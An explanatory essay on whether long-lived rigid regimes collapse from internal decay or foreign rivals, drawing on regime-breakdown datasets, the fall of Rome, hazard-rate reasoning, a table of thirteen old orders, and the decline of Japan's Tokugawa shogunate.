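# Do Rigid Regimes Fall from Internal Decay or from Foreign Rivals?

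## What does it mean for a regime to fall from inside or from outside?

A political regime is the set of rules, written and unwritten, that decides who governs a country and how those people keep power. Some regimes last for centuries but lose the ability to change, and eventually fall. Historians have argued about why since at least the eighteenth century. One explanation is internal decay, such as an empty treasury, a quarrelling elite, corruption, or revolt. The other is competition from an independent outside power strong enough to defeat the regime, force concessions from it, or simply outdo it.

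If internal decay is enough to bring down a rigid regime, every such regime will eventually fall, even without foreign rivals. If rigid regimes fall mainly because of foreign rivals, one with no rivals might last indefinitely. History offers no direct test, because no regime has ever governed the whole world, but advanced AI might one day allow a government or company to do so.

### Regime, state and rigidity

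*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) catalogues more than 1,900 regimes between 1789 and 2016, using a definition of a regime close to the one given above. Where the written rules differ from the real ones, it uses the real ones. If a constitution promises elections but a circle of officers picks the president, the officers' arrangement is the regime. A new leader who takes power under the existing rules therefore does not change the regime. A regime can also change while the same people stay in power, as when a military junta turns itself into a one-party government.

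A state is the independent political unit that a regime governs, and it usually outlives the regime. Iran's monarchy ended in 1979, but Iran remained a state. A state can also cease to exist, as Montenegro did in 1918 when it became part of the new Kingdom of Serbs, Croats and Slovenes. Political scientists call this state death.

Deciding where one regime ends and the next begins is partly a matter of judgement, and that judgement can affect whether regimes seem to fall from inside or from outside. In an earlier dataset, Geddes, Wright and Frantz treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as a single regime, which ended in a revolution. Djuve and colleagues divide the same years into three regimes, with breaks at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953, in which the CIA played a role whose size scholars dispute. Iran therefore has one collapse in the older dataset, a domestic one, and three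 in the newer dataset, two of which involved foreigners. Across the countries and years that both datasets cover, the older one has 487 regimes and the newer one 925.

Rigidity must be defined independently of whether the regime fell, because explaining a fall by rigidity is circular if the fall is the only evidence of rigidity. A rigid regime is one that has largely lost the ability to change its institutions when circumstances change, and an observer can look for that while the regime still stands. The telling sign is that the regime keeps failing to adopt an available remedy for a known problem. For example, officials warn in writing that the land tax no longer pays for the army, and a neighbour has already shown that a tax on trade works, but each time reformers propose one, in one reign after another, the families who profit from the old system block it.

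A single refusal to change is weak evidence that a regime is rigid. So is keeping old rules when nothing calls for new ones, since the regime may still be able to change. It is easier to judge rigidity by comparing the regime with others under the same pressure and counting only evidence from before the final crisis. Rigidity also comes in degrees. For example, a government may rebuild its entire army but leave the rules about who holds office unchanged.

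### Five routes to collapse

Foreigners can contribute to a regime's fall in several ways, some of them without firing a shot.

1. Conquest: a foreign power defeats the regime and takes its territory, as Spain did to the Inca Empire in the 1530s.
2. Defeat followed by domestic overthrow: Napoleon III surrendered to the Prussians at Sedan in September 1870, and two days later politicians in Paris proclaimed a republic.
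3. Foreign pressure that drains revenue or splits the elite: the French monarchy ran up enormous debts in its wars with Britain, and the search for new taxes opened the way to the revolution of 1789.
4. Loss of faith after comparison with richer outsiders: East Germans could see on West German television how much better their neighbours lived, and in 1989 they abandoned their government.
5. Collapse with no notable foreign part: Louis-Philippe of France abdicated in February 1848 after street fighting in Paris, with no foreign army or ultimatum in play.

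Conquest and the revolution of February 1848 seem to be clear cases of outside and inside causes, respectively. Most of the argument is about cases in between, such as the Tokugawa shogunate in Japan, the Qing dynasty in China and the Ottoman Empire, where a foreign power damaged the regime and its own subjects ended it.

In the dispute over rigid regimes, "outside" means foreign, so a coup by a country's own officers is an inside event. Djuve and colleagues, however, count popular uprisings and military coups among the "outside forces" that end regimes, because the people involved stand outside the ruling group.

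### The final blow and the weakness behind it

The proximate cause of a regime's fall is the event that directly ended it, such as a coup, surrender or abdication. Datasets mostly record proximate causes. Djuve and colleagues sort endings into 14 categories, including military coup, uprising, interstate war, foreign intervention and liberalisation guided by the rulers. In one version of their coding they record only the most important process, and in another they list every process that mattered.

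Montenegro shows why the coders needed both. Allied and Serbian troops had occupied the country by November 1918, when an assembly at Podgorica voted for union with the new kingdom. Critics have long objected that the assembly did not broadly represent Montenegrins. The coders had to choose between a voluntary transition and a Serbian intervention as the main cause. They chose the transition and noted the controversy. A reader who saw only that entry would attribute the regime's fall to domestic politics.

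A regime's fall has a proximate cause and underlying weaknesses that made the regime vulnerable to it. Both the cause and the weaknesses can be domestic or foreign. A disputed election that brings out the crowds is a domestic proximate cause, while a hostile neighbour can create a weakness by forcing a government to keep an expensive army on the border for generations. Identifying the proximate cause, such as an invasion or a mutiny, is therefore not enough to show whether a regime fell to foreign rivals or internal decay.

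### The argument over Rome

The oldest version of the dispute concerns the Western Roman Empire, whose last resident emperor lost the throne in 476. In the eighteenth century, Edward Gibbon's *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West* called the decline "the natural and inevitable effect of immoderate greatness". Gibbon argued that distant wars corrupted the legions, emperors who feared their own soldiers weakened army discipline to protect themselves, Christianity drained money and martial spirit, and the barbarians overwhelmed what was left. Arnold Toynbee, a twentieth-century British historian who compared whole civilisations, went further and concluded that nearly every civilisation that fell had destroyed itself, with foreign attackers only finishing off the dying. He dated the fatal damage to the civilisation that included Rome to the Peloponnesian War of 431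 BC, six centuries earlier than Gibbon supposed. *The Fall of Rome*, by the Oxford historians Ward-Perkins and Heather (2005), instead emphasises the invaders. It describes an empire that fought hard to survive but lost to violent invasion, with each lost province taking away some of the farmland whose taxes paid for the army. Ward-Perkins adds that the eastern half survived mainly because a strip of sea protected its richest lands.

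Part of this disagreement is about whether a civilisation or a government fell. Toynbee used "breakdown" to mean the end of a civilisation's growth, which could come many centuries before its conquest. Over so long a period, a historian can always find some earlier domestic quarrel to blame. But Toynbee granted that the Inca Empire, a particular government, would probably have lasted several centuries longer if Europeans had never crossed the Atlantic, which is a concession to those who think regimes fall to foreign rivals.

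Heather has a sharper argument against decay. Rome had always had a farm economy that could not expand quickly, a thin bureaucracy and a habit of civil war, so these limits cannot explain why it collapsed in the fifth century in particular. Its neighbours, however, had changed. Persia became a superpower in the third century and tied down about a third of the Roman army from then on, and the peoples beyond the Rhine and Danube formed larger and stronger groups. This explains the timing well, but it does less to rule out the old weaknesses as a cause, because a flaw that does little harm for centuries may become fatal once a strong enemy appears. Rome was also not obviously rigid. After three huge defeats by Persia, it took about fifty painful years to raise bigger armies and the money to pay for them, but a regime that had lost the ability to change could hardly have done so.

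### A counterfactual test

A better way to assign causes is to ask whether the regime would have survived that decade without the rival, and whether it would have survived with the rival but without the rigidity.

A rigid regime fell from outside if it would have survived the decade without its rival, but flexibility would not have saved it from so strong an enemy. It fell from inside if flexibility would have saved it, but it would have collapsed even without an enemy. If either change would have saved it, the two causes worked together, and calling one of them the real cause is a matter of taste. If neither change alone would have saved it, either each cause was enough to bring it down by itself or something else was at work, such as a famine. The answers depend on the period chosen, here a decade, because almost any regime will survive the next week and almost none will last a thousand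 years.

Historians can't rerun events to test why a regime fell, so they compare cases. The two halves of the Roman Empire are useful to compare because they shared much of their law, administration and military tradition, but only the West fell in the fifth century. Ward-Perkins takes this as evidence that geography mattered more than structure. Even Gibbon attributed much of the East's survival to the site of Constantinople.

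The test also requires deciding how much of the rival to remove. Removing Persia as well as the barbarian armies of 406 would give Rome back a third of its army and decades of revenue. A rival may also owe its strength to the regime it threatens. Heather argues that a large, aggressive empire pushes its neighbours to organise until they can resist it. If so, Rome would have had to be smaller or less aggressive to avoid having strong neighbours. Conversely, a visibly weak government invites attack.

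### Measuring the risk

Single cases rarely give a clear yes or no, so it helps to think in probabilities. The hazard rate is the chance that a regime still standing at the start of a year falls during that year. Research on lifespans uses the same idea; *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* explains that the hazard rate there is the risk that a living individual will soon die.

Suppose the hazard, h, stays the same every year. With a hazard of 2%, 98% of regimes get through the first year, 98% of those get through the second, and so on. For small risks the share still standing after t years is very close to

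S(t) = exp(−ht)

and the average lifetime is 1/h years, or 50 years at a hazard of 2%. A constant hazard means that age makes no difference: a regime that has lasted three centuries is exactly as likely to fall next year as one that took power last spring.

Whether real regimes behave this way is an open question. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, found that the lifetimes of empires fit the constant-hazard pattern with a typical scale of 300 years, which implies a risk of about 0.33% a year. Haywood, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, found the same pattern in the reigns of Chinese emperors over two millennia, half of which ended within ten years, though these are rulers, not regimes. An article on the website Resilience reports that in two larger databases of states, the risk instead rose over a state's first two centuries or so and then levelled off. The risk also varies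 by period. Djuve and colleagues, who count even short-lived regimes, found that 1% to 5% broke down in a typical year between 1880 and the First World War, compared with about 20% in the revolutionary year of 1848.

A constant hazard is still good enough to show how two causes can combine. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Risk of falling each year | Average lifetime | Chance of lasting 100 years |
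|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rigid nor facing a rival | 0.2% | 500 years | 82% |
| Rigid, no rival | 0.4% | 250 years | 67% |
| Rival, not rigid | 0.4% | 250 years | 67% |
| Rigid and facing a rival | 2% | 50 years | 14% |

Together, rigidity and the rival raise the risk from a base of 0.2% to 2%, an increase of 1.8 percentage points. Without the rival, the risk would be 0.4%, so a historian could fairly attribute 1.6 of the 1.8 points, or 89%, to the rival. Without the rigidity, the risk would also be 0.4%, so a second historian could fairly attribute 89% to rigidity. Both calculations are correct, yet the shares add up to 178% because both historians count the 1.4 points that appear only when rigidity and the rival are present together. Each factor alone adds just 0.2 points.

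Epidemiologists face the same problem when several exposures contribute to one disease. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the shares for separate exposures can sum to more than 100%, so it gives each combination of causes its own share. For the invented regime, this method attributes 11% to rigidity alone, 11% to the rival alone and 78% to the two together.

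Only evidence can settle how strongly the two causes reinforce each other. If their effects merely added up, the rigid regime with a rival would face an annual risk of 0.6% and last 167 years on average, and losing the rival would extend that only to 250 years. With the figures in the table, losing the rival extends the average from 50 years to 250.

Even a regime with five times the life expectancy will eventually fall if its hazard stays above some fixed level, however low. At 0.4% a year, fewer than 2 regimes in 100 would last a thousand years. To have any real chance of lasting for ever, a regime would need a hazard that keeps shrinking towards zero. If the 0.4% declined gradually, halving every century, the regime's chance of never falling would be about 56%.

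## How often do foreign powers bring regimes down?

Most regimes fall to people in their own country. Djuve and colleagues found that the most common endings since 1789 were coups and changes steered by the rulers. The published version of their Historical Regimes Data covers more than 2,000 regimes in 197 countries, colonies and other territories. Foreign powers played a much larger part in the fall of famous orders that had lasted for centuries. Part of this difference is real, and part depends on what counts as a regime and as an ending.

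### Thirteen ways to fall

One of the dataset's 14 codes marks regimes that still exist, and the other 13 mark ways a regime can fall. Two of those 13 are plainly foreign: losing a war against another state, and any other foreign intervention.

The table below ranks the 13 by how often they occur in the whole dataset. In their working paper, Djuve and colleagues show the overall shares in a bar chart without percentages, but they print the codes for every regime in Mexico, China, Serbia, France and Russia. The last column counts the endings in those five countries.

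| How the regime ended | Rank in the whole dataset | Endings in the five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Other change guided by the rulers | 1 | 20 |
| Military coup | 2 | 10 |
| Liberalisation guided by the rulers | 3 | 4 |
| Loss in a war between states | 4 | 13 |
| Other foreign intervention | 5 | 4 |
| Coup by a group other than the military | 6 | 10 |
| Popular uprising | 7 | 12 |
| Self-coup, in which a sitting leader seizes more power | 8 | 8 |
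| Loss in a civil war | 9 | 7 |
| Some other process | 10 | 3 |
| Liberalisation without the rulers' guidance | 11 | 2 |
| Assassination of the leader | 12 | 3 |
| Natural death of the leader | 13 | 1 |
| Total | | 97 |

The two foreign codes account for 17 of the 97 endings, or 18%. For the whole dataset, the foreign share of completed endings must be between roughly a tenth and a third. About 9% of all regimes still existed when the data stop. The chart shows more war losses than survivors, and fewer foreign interventions than survivors, so war losses make up at least 9% of all regimes and interventions at most 9%. Three domestic endings are each more common than war loss, so the foreign total must be below about 30% of all regimes, or a third of those that had ended.

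These shares give every regime equal weight, however briefly it lasted. Djuve (2021), in *Regime Transitions Revisited*, mentions a Bolivian general, Alberto Natusch, who ruled for 16 days in 1979, and the Tokugawa shogunate, which she dates from January 1615 to January 1868. Each adds one ending to the count. Countries with frequent coups therefore dominate the count. Bolivia has had 45 regimes, Mexico 43 and Peru 41, while Japan has had 6. Mexico accounts for 42 of the 97 endings in the table but only two of the foreign ones. In the other four countries, 15 of the 55 endings, or 27%, were foreign.

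Defeats in war ended regimes most often around the Napoleonic Wars and the end of the Second World War, with smaller peaks in the 1860s and 1870s and after the First World War. Since the mid-1990s, sitting rulers have led more than half of all regime changes, according to Djuve. One great war can bring down many governments at once, so a hundred wartime endings are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent cases would be.

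If foreign enemies mostly finished off regimes that were already decaying, signs of domestic trouble should come before defeats. Djuve and colleagues checked this in part by relating each country's circumstances in one year to the fate of its regime in the next. Low income strongly predicts popular uprisings but not defeat in war. Slow growth has almost the same estimated link with defeat in war as with uprisings (coefficients of −0.014 and −0.015), although the war estimate rests on fewer observations and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Poor regimes therefore do not seem especially likely to fall through war, but stagnating ones may be. Even a link with stagnation would be hard to interpret, because a war that is going badly also slows growth.

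### One fall, several codes

Djuve and colleagues divide the Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644, into six regimes from 1722 onwards. These ended with foreign intervention in 1860, a palace coup in 1861, a self-coup in 1875, another palace coup in 1898, defeat in war in 1900 and a popular uprising in 1912. They also count two foreign occupations of Beijing as separate regimes, the first of which lasted 12 days. Foreigners caused two of the six Qing endings, but most people would count only the last ending, in which the dynasty's own subjects overthrew it.

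Even endings coded as domestic can have a foreign element. China's 1898 coup ended reforms that the emperor had begun because he feared foreign powers would carve up the country. The coders describe this in their notes but code the ending only as a coup. In Mexico in 1844, news that the United States planned to annex Texas led President Santa Anna to conscript troops and tax a country already deep in debt. He lost support, and a general overthrew him. Less than two years later, another general overthrew a president who had failed to defend Mexico against the United States. Both endings are military coups in the data.

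The line between a popular uprising and a loss in war can be fine, as Russia and France show. Russia's monarchy collapsed in March 1917, in the third year of a disastrous war with Germany and Austria-Hungary. The coders call this a popular uprising, and their longer list of every process that mattered adds only unguided liberalisation, not war. France's Second Empire also fell to a crowd in the capital during a losing war, in 1870, yet the coders class that as a loss in war. There is a reasonable case for this. Under their rules, a war ends a regime if it drives out the government or leaves it almost unable to govern. Napoleon III was a prisoner of the Prussians when the Paris crowd acted, while the tsar still had millions of men in the field. But the rule means that a regime exhausted by war but not yet beaten will usually count as a domestic failure.

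The Soviet Union's end in 1991 is coded in the data as liberalisation without the rulers' guidance. That describes the final months well enough, but it doesn't show how much the long contest with the United States contributed, because there is no code for a regime that a rival has exhausted in an arms race or discredited by being richer. Djuve describes the Tokugawa shogunate as overthrown in the Meiji Restoration, the takeover by the shogun's Japanese opponents that ended in January 1868. That might fairly be labelled a coup, a civil war or an uprising, but none of these labels would record the American warships that had forced their way into Edo Bay in 1853.

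The largest category also includes some changes that involved foreign powers. The coders usually record a colony's peaceful independence as a change guided by its rulers, although those rulers were foreigners. They use the same code for the end of the foreign occupation of Beijing in 1901, even though the occupying powers dictated the settlement.

There is also an opposite bias, most clearly in Serbia. Seven of its 17 endings have a foreign code, the most of any of the five countries. Foreigners defeated a government of Serbs or Yugoslavs in only three of the seven: the Ottomans retook Belgrade from rebels in 1813, and Germany and its allies overran the country in 1915 and 1941. Two more, in 1918 and 1945, were defeats of the occupiers. The last two were gains for Serbia. The coders classify the autonomy that the Ottoman Empire granted it in 1830 as foreign intervention, and the Ottoman defeat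 that made it independent in 1878 as loss in war.

China's war loss of 1945 is really Japan's, and France's of 1944 is the end of the Vichy government, which had collaborated with the German occupiers. Removing these two and the four misleading Serbian cases cuts the foreign total for the five countries from 17 to 11. Adding the Chinese coup of 1898, the two Mexican coups and the Russian uprising of March 1917 raises it to 15. The total changes little, but more than a quarter of the cases on the corrected list are new. The overall share is therefore more trustworthy than the code for any particular regime.

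Ordinary disagreement between coders is a smaller problem. A second coder worked through 52 regimes in six Latin American countries, most of them chosen because they looked difficult to code. The two coders agreed on both the date and the type of ending for 39 regimes, and on the date but not the type for another five.

### Dictatorships since 1946

Foreign powers play a smaller role in a narrower dataset. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They count an autocracy as ended when it loses a competitive election and lets the winner take office, when force removes it and a different regime replaces it, or when its leaders change the basic rules about who may rule. Force includes invasions, coups, uprisings and civil wars.

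QoG's *Regime Failure*, a codebook entry from the Quality of Government Institute in Gothenburg, lists their ten codes for how each regime ended, including "Foreign imposition or invasion". The well-known cases are few: Tanzania drove out Idi Amin of Uganda in 1979, Vietnam removed the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia the same year, and the United States toppled Manuel Noriega in Panama in 1989, the Taliban in 2001 and Saddam Hussein in 2003. Three times as many would still be only about 5% of the 280 regimes, and a somewhat larger share of those that had ended by 2010.

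Geddes and colleagues also avoid the problem with Serbia. They put countries occupied by foreign troops in a separate category, so they do not count the end of an occupation as the defeat of an autocracy. But their figures are of little use for studying older empires, because the data begin just as outright conquest was becoming rare.

### When the state dies as well

Counting states gives almost the opposite picture. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal treats a state as dead when it formally loses control over its foreign policy to another state. She counted 66 deaths among the roughly 200 states that have existed since 1816, and about three-quarters of the deaths were violent. States caught between two rival powers were especially likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take the territory first. This danger comes from a state's location,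 so a well-run government faces it as much as a badly run one.

Foreign powers account for a larger share of state deaths than of regime falls, partly because of how state death is defined. A coup ends a regime but leaves the state in place. A state dies when another state takes over its foreign policy, so nearly every state death involves an outsider. A high foreign share among state deaths therefore doesn't show that foreigners are the main danger to rulers. The interesting variation is in how often state death happens and whether it is violent.

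State death is also much rarer than regime breakdown. Of the 197 territories that Djuve and colleagues follow, only 24 disappear before 2016, compared with some 1,700 regimes. Twenty-one of the 24 are German and Italian states that became part of Germany or Italy, the last of them East Germany in 1990. Two of these, Prussia and Sardinia, led the mergers, so they can hardly count as victims. Japan, China, Russia and Turkey all continue after their old regimes fall. The coders treat the Ottoman Empire and Turkey as a single polity from 1730 onwards, so the end of the sultanate counts only as a change of regime.

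Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Fazal credits a norm against conquest, upheld particularly by the United States, and argues that powerful states began replacing governments they disliked instead of taking their territory. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, removed Saddam Hussein's regime but left the state in existence. Counting only annexations therefore understates the threat that foreign powers pose to regimes.

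### Thirteen long-lived orders

None of these datasets isolates regimes that lasted for centuries and then fell, which matter most here. The table below is an original count based on standard histories. It covers 13 well-known orders that lasted at least 200 years and ended between 1644 and 1922. An order here means the rule of one dynasty or one basic constitution, so several would each count as many regimes under the rules of the Historical Regimes Data. Venice's order starts in 1297, when a fixed group of families began to close off membership of its Great Council.

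| Order | Length of rule | Proximate cause of the end | Rival's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ming China | 1368–1644 (276 years) | Rebels took Beijing and the emperor hanged himself | Pressure from long wars with the Manchus (disputed) |
| Safavid Iran | 1501–1722 (221 years) | An Afghan army starved the capital, Isfahan, into surrender | Conquest (disputed) |
| Ayutthaya, in Siam | 1351–1767 (416 years) | A Burmese army sacked the capital | Conquest |
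| Bourbon France | 1589–1792 (203 years) | Insurgents stormed the royal palace in Paris | Pressure from war debts, then invasion |
| Poland-Lithuania | 1569–1795 (226 years) | Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what was left of it | Conquest |
| Venice | 1297–1797 (500 years) | The Great Council dissolved the republic under a French ultimatum | Conquest |
| Mughal India | 1526–1857 (331 years) | British forces took Delhi and captured the last emperor | Conquest (disputed) |
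| Tokugawa Japan | 1603–1868 (265 years) | Hostile domains seized the court and beat the shogun's army | Pressure |
| Joseon Korea | 1392–1910 (518 years) | Japan annexed the country | Conquest |
| Qing China | 1644–1912 (268 years) | Soldiers mutinied and the provinces broke away | Pressure |
| Romanov Russia | 1613–1917 (304 years) | The capital rose, its garrison mutinied and the tsar abdicated | Defeat, then overthrow (disputed) |
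| Habsburg Austria | 1526–1918 (392 years) | Subject nations declared independence and the emperor gave up power | Defeat, then overthrow |
| Ottoman Empire | About 1299–1922 (623 years) | A nationalist assembly in Ankara abolished the sultanate | Defeat, then overthrow |

Foreign powers conquered six of the 13 regimes. The other seven fell at home, three of them to their own people during or after a losing war and four after a period of foreign pressure. Foreign rivals played more than a minor part in all 13 cases.

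Four rows are open to argument. The Afghans who took Isfahan came from Kandahar, which had been a Safavid province until it revolted in 1709, so the war could be counted as a civil war. The Mughal emperor of 1857 lived on a British pension and had no army of his own. His dynasty had lost most of its real power more than a century earlier, largely because its own governors stopped obeying Delhi. In China, the Manchus took Beijing from the rebels within weeks of the emperor's suicide and spent until 1662 destroying the Ming courts that survived in the south, which looks much like conquest. The Russian army had suffered terribly by March 1917 but had not yet lost the war.

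If all of these cases are decided against the foreign explanation, four of the 13 orders fell to conquest (31%) and six fell either to conquest or after defeat (46%). If they are all decided in its favour, the figures rise to seven (54%) and ten (77%). The combined share is therefore higher than that of the foreign codes in the Historical Regimes Data, which is at most about a third. This comparison is a little generous to the foreign explanation, because those coders would probably have classed some of the overthrows after defeat as uprisings.

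Foreign powers account for a much larger share of endings among old orders than among regimes in general. One likely reason is that the regimes most prone to coups never grow old. Geddes and colleagues found that about 13% of military regimes since 1946 failed in a typical year, but only about 2% of monarchies. A count of all endings therefore includes many juntas overthrown by other juntas, while a list of orders that survived for two centuries consists mainly of monarchies that kept their generals and royal relatives in check. Once a regime has dealt with its domestic dangers, foreign ones make up a larger share of the remaining risk, even if foreign enemies are no more threatening to an old regime than to a young one.

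No row in the table shows little foreign involvement, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because every large state in Europe and Asia had threatening neighbours in most decades. A historian who searches for foreign pressure before a collapse will nearly always find some. The same regimes also survived blows that seem worse than the ones that accompanied their fall. Joseon Korea outlasted two Japanese invasions in the 1590s and submission to the Manchus in 1637. The Habsburgs kept their throne after Napoleon occupied Vienna twice, and the Qing kept theirs for half a century after British and French troops burned the emperor's summer palace. Measuring how much foreign pressure or defeat raises the risk of collapse would require counting these survivals as well.

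The percentages also depend on the choice of orders, because with only 13 rows each addition shifts them noticeably. Adding the Crimean Khanate, which Russia annexed in 1783, and the Dutch Republic, which collapsed under a French invasion in 1795, would strengthen the case for foreign causes. Extending the period to include Ethiopia's Solomonic dynasty, which claimed the throne from 1270 until soldiers deposed Haile Selassie in 1974, would strengthen the case for domestic causes.

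### Old is not the same as rigid

A regime's long survival is poor evidence that it was rigid, and may even be evidence that it wasn't. The Ottoman sultan destroyed his obsolete infantry corps in 1826 and built a new army. The Habsburgs turned their empire into a dual monarchy with Hungary in 1867, a year after losing a war to Prussia. The Romanovs freed the serfs in 1861, five years after losing the Crimean War. These reforms may not have gone far enough, but the regimes were still able to change.

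Poland-Lithuania is the hardest case in the table to classify as a rigid regime. For more than a century, a single member of its parliament could block all legislation. In May 1791 it adopted a new constitution that abolished this veto and strengthened the central government. Russia invaded the following year, with the support of Polish nobles who wanted the old system back, and neither the reforms nor the country survived. Earlier rigidity had surely left Poland too weak to resist, but the immediate trigger for the invasion was its attempt to reform. Its final years therefore don't fit an account of unbroken decay, or one in which foreigners removed a regime that could not reform.

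The table also has no ratings of how rigid each order was before its final crisis, and it includes only orders that fell. It can show that foreign rivals were usually involved when a famous old order ended, but not that they are especially likely to bring down rigid ones.

The other weakness is that seven of the 13 orders ended close together, between 1857 and 1922. They include the Tokugawa, Qing and Ottoman regimes, which supply most of the best-known examples. For much of that period, a few industrial countries had steamships, railways and modern artillery, and most of the agrarian empires they confronted could not yet make their own. A gap that wide is unusual in history, and it could have brought down flexible regimes as well as rigid ones. The seven cases are also not independent, since the First World War alone accounts for the last three.

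Foreign powers also conquered old orders before the industrial period. Of the six orders that ended before 1800, four fell to conquest, or three if the Afghans count as rebels. Burma had no industrial advantage over Ayutthaya, and Russia, Prussia and Austria were still agrarian when they divided Poland. Strong rivals could evidently destroy old orders without a technological revolution, although six cases are far too few to estimate how often this happened.

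## What brought down the Tokugawa shogunate?

The Tokugawa shogunate was the military government that ruled Japan from Edo, now Tokyo, between 1603 and 1868. Its head, the shogun, governed in the name of an emperor in Kyoto who had almost no power of his own. American warships forced their way into Edo Bay in 1853, and less than 15 years later Japanese armies overthrew the shogunate. Foreign pressure contributed to its fall, but no foreign army took part.

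### A long peace with strict rules

*Asia's Little Divergence* (Sng and Moriguchi, 2014) reports that the shogun controlled only about 15% of Japan's arable land. Some 260 lords ran most of the rest as nearly independent domains, and the shogun had no right to tax them. He kept them obedient through alternate attendance, which required each lord to spend every other year in Edo and keep his wife and children there as hostages. The shogunate also allowed only one castle per domain, limited the number of troops and banned ocean-going ships (Saylor Academy, *From the Edo Period to Meiji Restoration in Japan*). Birth decided whether a man was a samurai, peasant, artisan or merchant, and a samurai's family rank decided which offices he could hold. From the 1630s, the Dutch were the only Europeans who could trade with Japan, and they had to do so from a single island in Nagasaki harbour. Japanese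 people who travelled abroad faced the death penalty (Merchants and Mechanics, *The Transformation of Japan after the Meiji Restoration*, 2017). After the shogun's army crushed a Christian and peasant revolt at Shimabara in 1638, the country had no major war for more than two centuries.

### Trouble before the Americans came

Peace enriched merchants but left the samurai poor. *The Last Fifteen Years of the Tokugawa Shogunate*, by the economic historian Eijiro Honjo, describes how the samurai could no longer live on their income from the land once the economy ran on money. Samurai and lords borrowed from merchants to get by. By about 1830, the large south-western domain of Satsuma owed roughly 5 million ryo, when one ryo bought very roughly a year's rice for one person. Satsuma later told its lenders to accept repayment over 250 years, without interest.

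The shogunate covered its deficits by forcing merchants to hand over money and by reissuing coins with less precious metal. The money supply grew by 60% between 1818 and 1829 and by another 20% between 1832 and 1837, and prices nearly doubled, according to doc.surf's *Tokugawa coinage*.

Then harvests failed for several years from 1833, causing the Tenpo famine. The shogunate's population count fell from about 27.1 million in 1834 to 25.9 million in 1840, though some of the missing had probably just left their registered villages. In 1837 Oshio Heihachiro, a retired police official in Osaka, led about 300 followers against officials and merchants whom he blamed for the hunger. Fire destroyed around a fifth of the city, but troops put down the revolt within a day.

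The shogunate tried to reform between 1841 and 1843. Its chief minister, Mizuno Tadakuni, dissolved the merchant guilds to lower prices, ordered migrants in Edo back to their villages and tried to take over valuable land around Edo and Osaka. The landholders resisted, Mizuno lost office, and the shogunate restored the guilds in 1851.

The regime survived all of this without a single lord taking up arms against it. Its tax base also held up, and Sng and Moriguchi found that its revenue grew roughly in step with the population up to 1850. Soon afterwards it began to run a deficit, which averaged 740,000 ryo a year in the three years to 1856, as the economist Yoshiaki Shikano reports in *再考：幕末における金貨の大量流出*, a study of the gold outflow that followed the opening of the ports. But part of this deficit already came from spending on defence against foreign powers. By Honjo's figures, the forts that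 the shogunate began building off Edo in 1853 cost about 750,000 ryo, equal to a third of the three-year shortfall.

### Treaties without the emperor's approval

Foreign pressure began to change policy before Perry arrived. News that Britain was defeating China in the Opium War of 1839–42 reached Japan through Nagasaki. In 1842 the shogunate dropped its 1825 order to drive off foreign ships and told officials to give them food, fuel and water before asking them to leave.

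Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with four warships in July 1853 and demanded diplomatic and trade relations. The Dutch had warned the shogunate a year earlier, but it had made few preparations. According to petitions that Honjo cites, many samurai did not own usable armour. Perry left with a promise of an answer, returned in early 1854, and obtained a treaty that opened two small ports, Shimoda and Hakodate, to American ships. In 1858 the American consul Townsend Harris negotiated a much broader treaty that opened five ports to trade and let American merchants live in Edo and Osaka. The Netherlands, Russia, Britain and France soon obtained similar terms.

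The shogunate's handling of these demands did as much damage as the demands themselves. In 1853 it asked all the lords for their opinions, which it had never done before. Some wanted war and some wanted to stall. Others would allow trade for five or ten years while Japan built up its defences, and a few favoured trade for its own sake. This consultation invited lords who had once simply obeyed to take part in national policy. In 1858 the shogunate asked the emperor to approve the Harris treaty. He refused, and the shogunate signed anyway. Its opponents could now accuse it of disobeying the emperor as well as giving in to foreigners. The minister responsible, Ii Naosuke, punished many of the critics, and in March 1860 a band of samurai killed him outside the gates of Edo Castle.

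### How to turn four dollars into twelve

The treaties also upset the currency. Japan's closed economy had let the government value silver coins far above their metal content, as the American Numismatic Society's *Gold Coinage in Pre-Meiji Japan* explains, because nobody could take advantage by trading with the outside world. The main silver coin, the ichibu, was a token, like most modern coins. Four of them bought one gold koban, worth one ryo. Harris, however, insisted that foreign and Japanese silver coins change hands weight for weight. Koning, in *The Great Japanese Gold Trade of 1859*, works through what a foreign trader could do next:

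1. Bring 4 Mexican silver dollars to Japan, each containing about 24.5 grams of silver.
2. Exchange them by weight for 12 ichibu, since 100 dollars bought 311 ichibu.
3. Exchange the 12 ichibu for 3 koban, which together contained about 19 grams of gold.
4. Sell the gold abroad, where it was worth about 15.5 times its weight in silver. The 19 grams fetched about 294 grams of silver, or 12 dollars.

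A trader could therefore triple his money on each trip, before costs. The shogunate responded by issuing a heavier silver coin with half the face value of the ichibu, which would have removed the profit. The British and American envoys protested that this broke the treaties, and the shogunate withdrew the coin after about three weeks.

Foreign bullying was only partly to blame, though. Harris's first draft banned the export of Japanese coins, but Shikano shows that the shogunate itself proposed to allow it, in a clumsy attempt to avoid exchanging currencies at all. Without that change, foreigners could not legally have taken the gold out of the country.

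The outflow was also much smaller than people once thought. *The Economics of Gold Coin Outflow in 1860s* (Takahashi 2020) reviews estimates of it, starting with one of 20 million ryo made in 1890. *Ryogae struggling for survival, 1859–1868* (Tamaki 1995) puts the loss at 100,000 to 150,000 ryo, not counting gold that left through other channels. Shikano accepts a similar figure, about 1% of the main gold coinage then in use. The outflow was small partly because traders could not get enough ichibu. At first the mint could make only 16,000 a day for them, enough to exchange about 5,300 dollars.

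The shogunate's remedy for the gold outflow did more harm than the outflow itself. In 1860 it cut the gold in its coins by about two-thirds, which ended the trade but also let the same amount of gold make three times as much money. Foreign demand for silk and tea pushed prices up as well. By the civil war in 1868, prices had risen by more than 650% on average, and rice by as much as 800%, according to Künker's *A New Currency for a New Japan*. Künker is a coin auction house, so these figures are only a rough guide, but nobody doubts that inflation was severe. Samurai with incomes fixed in coin suffered badly.

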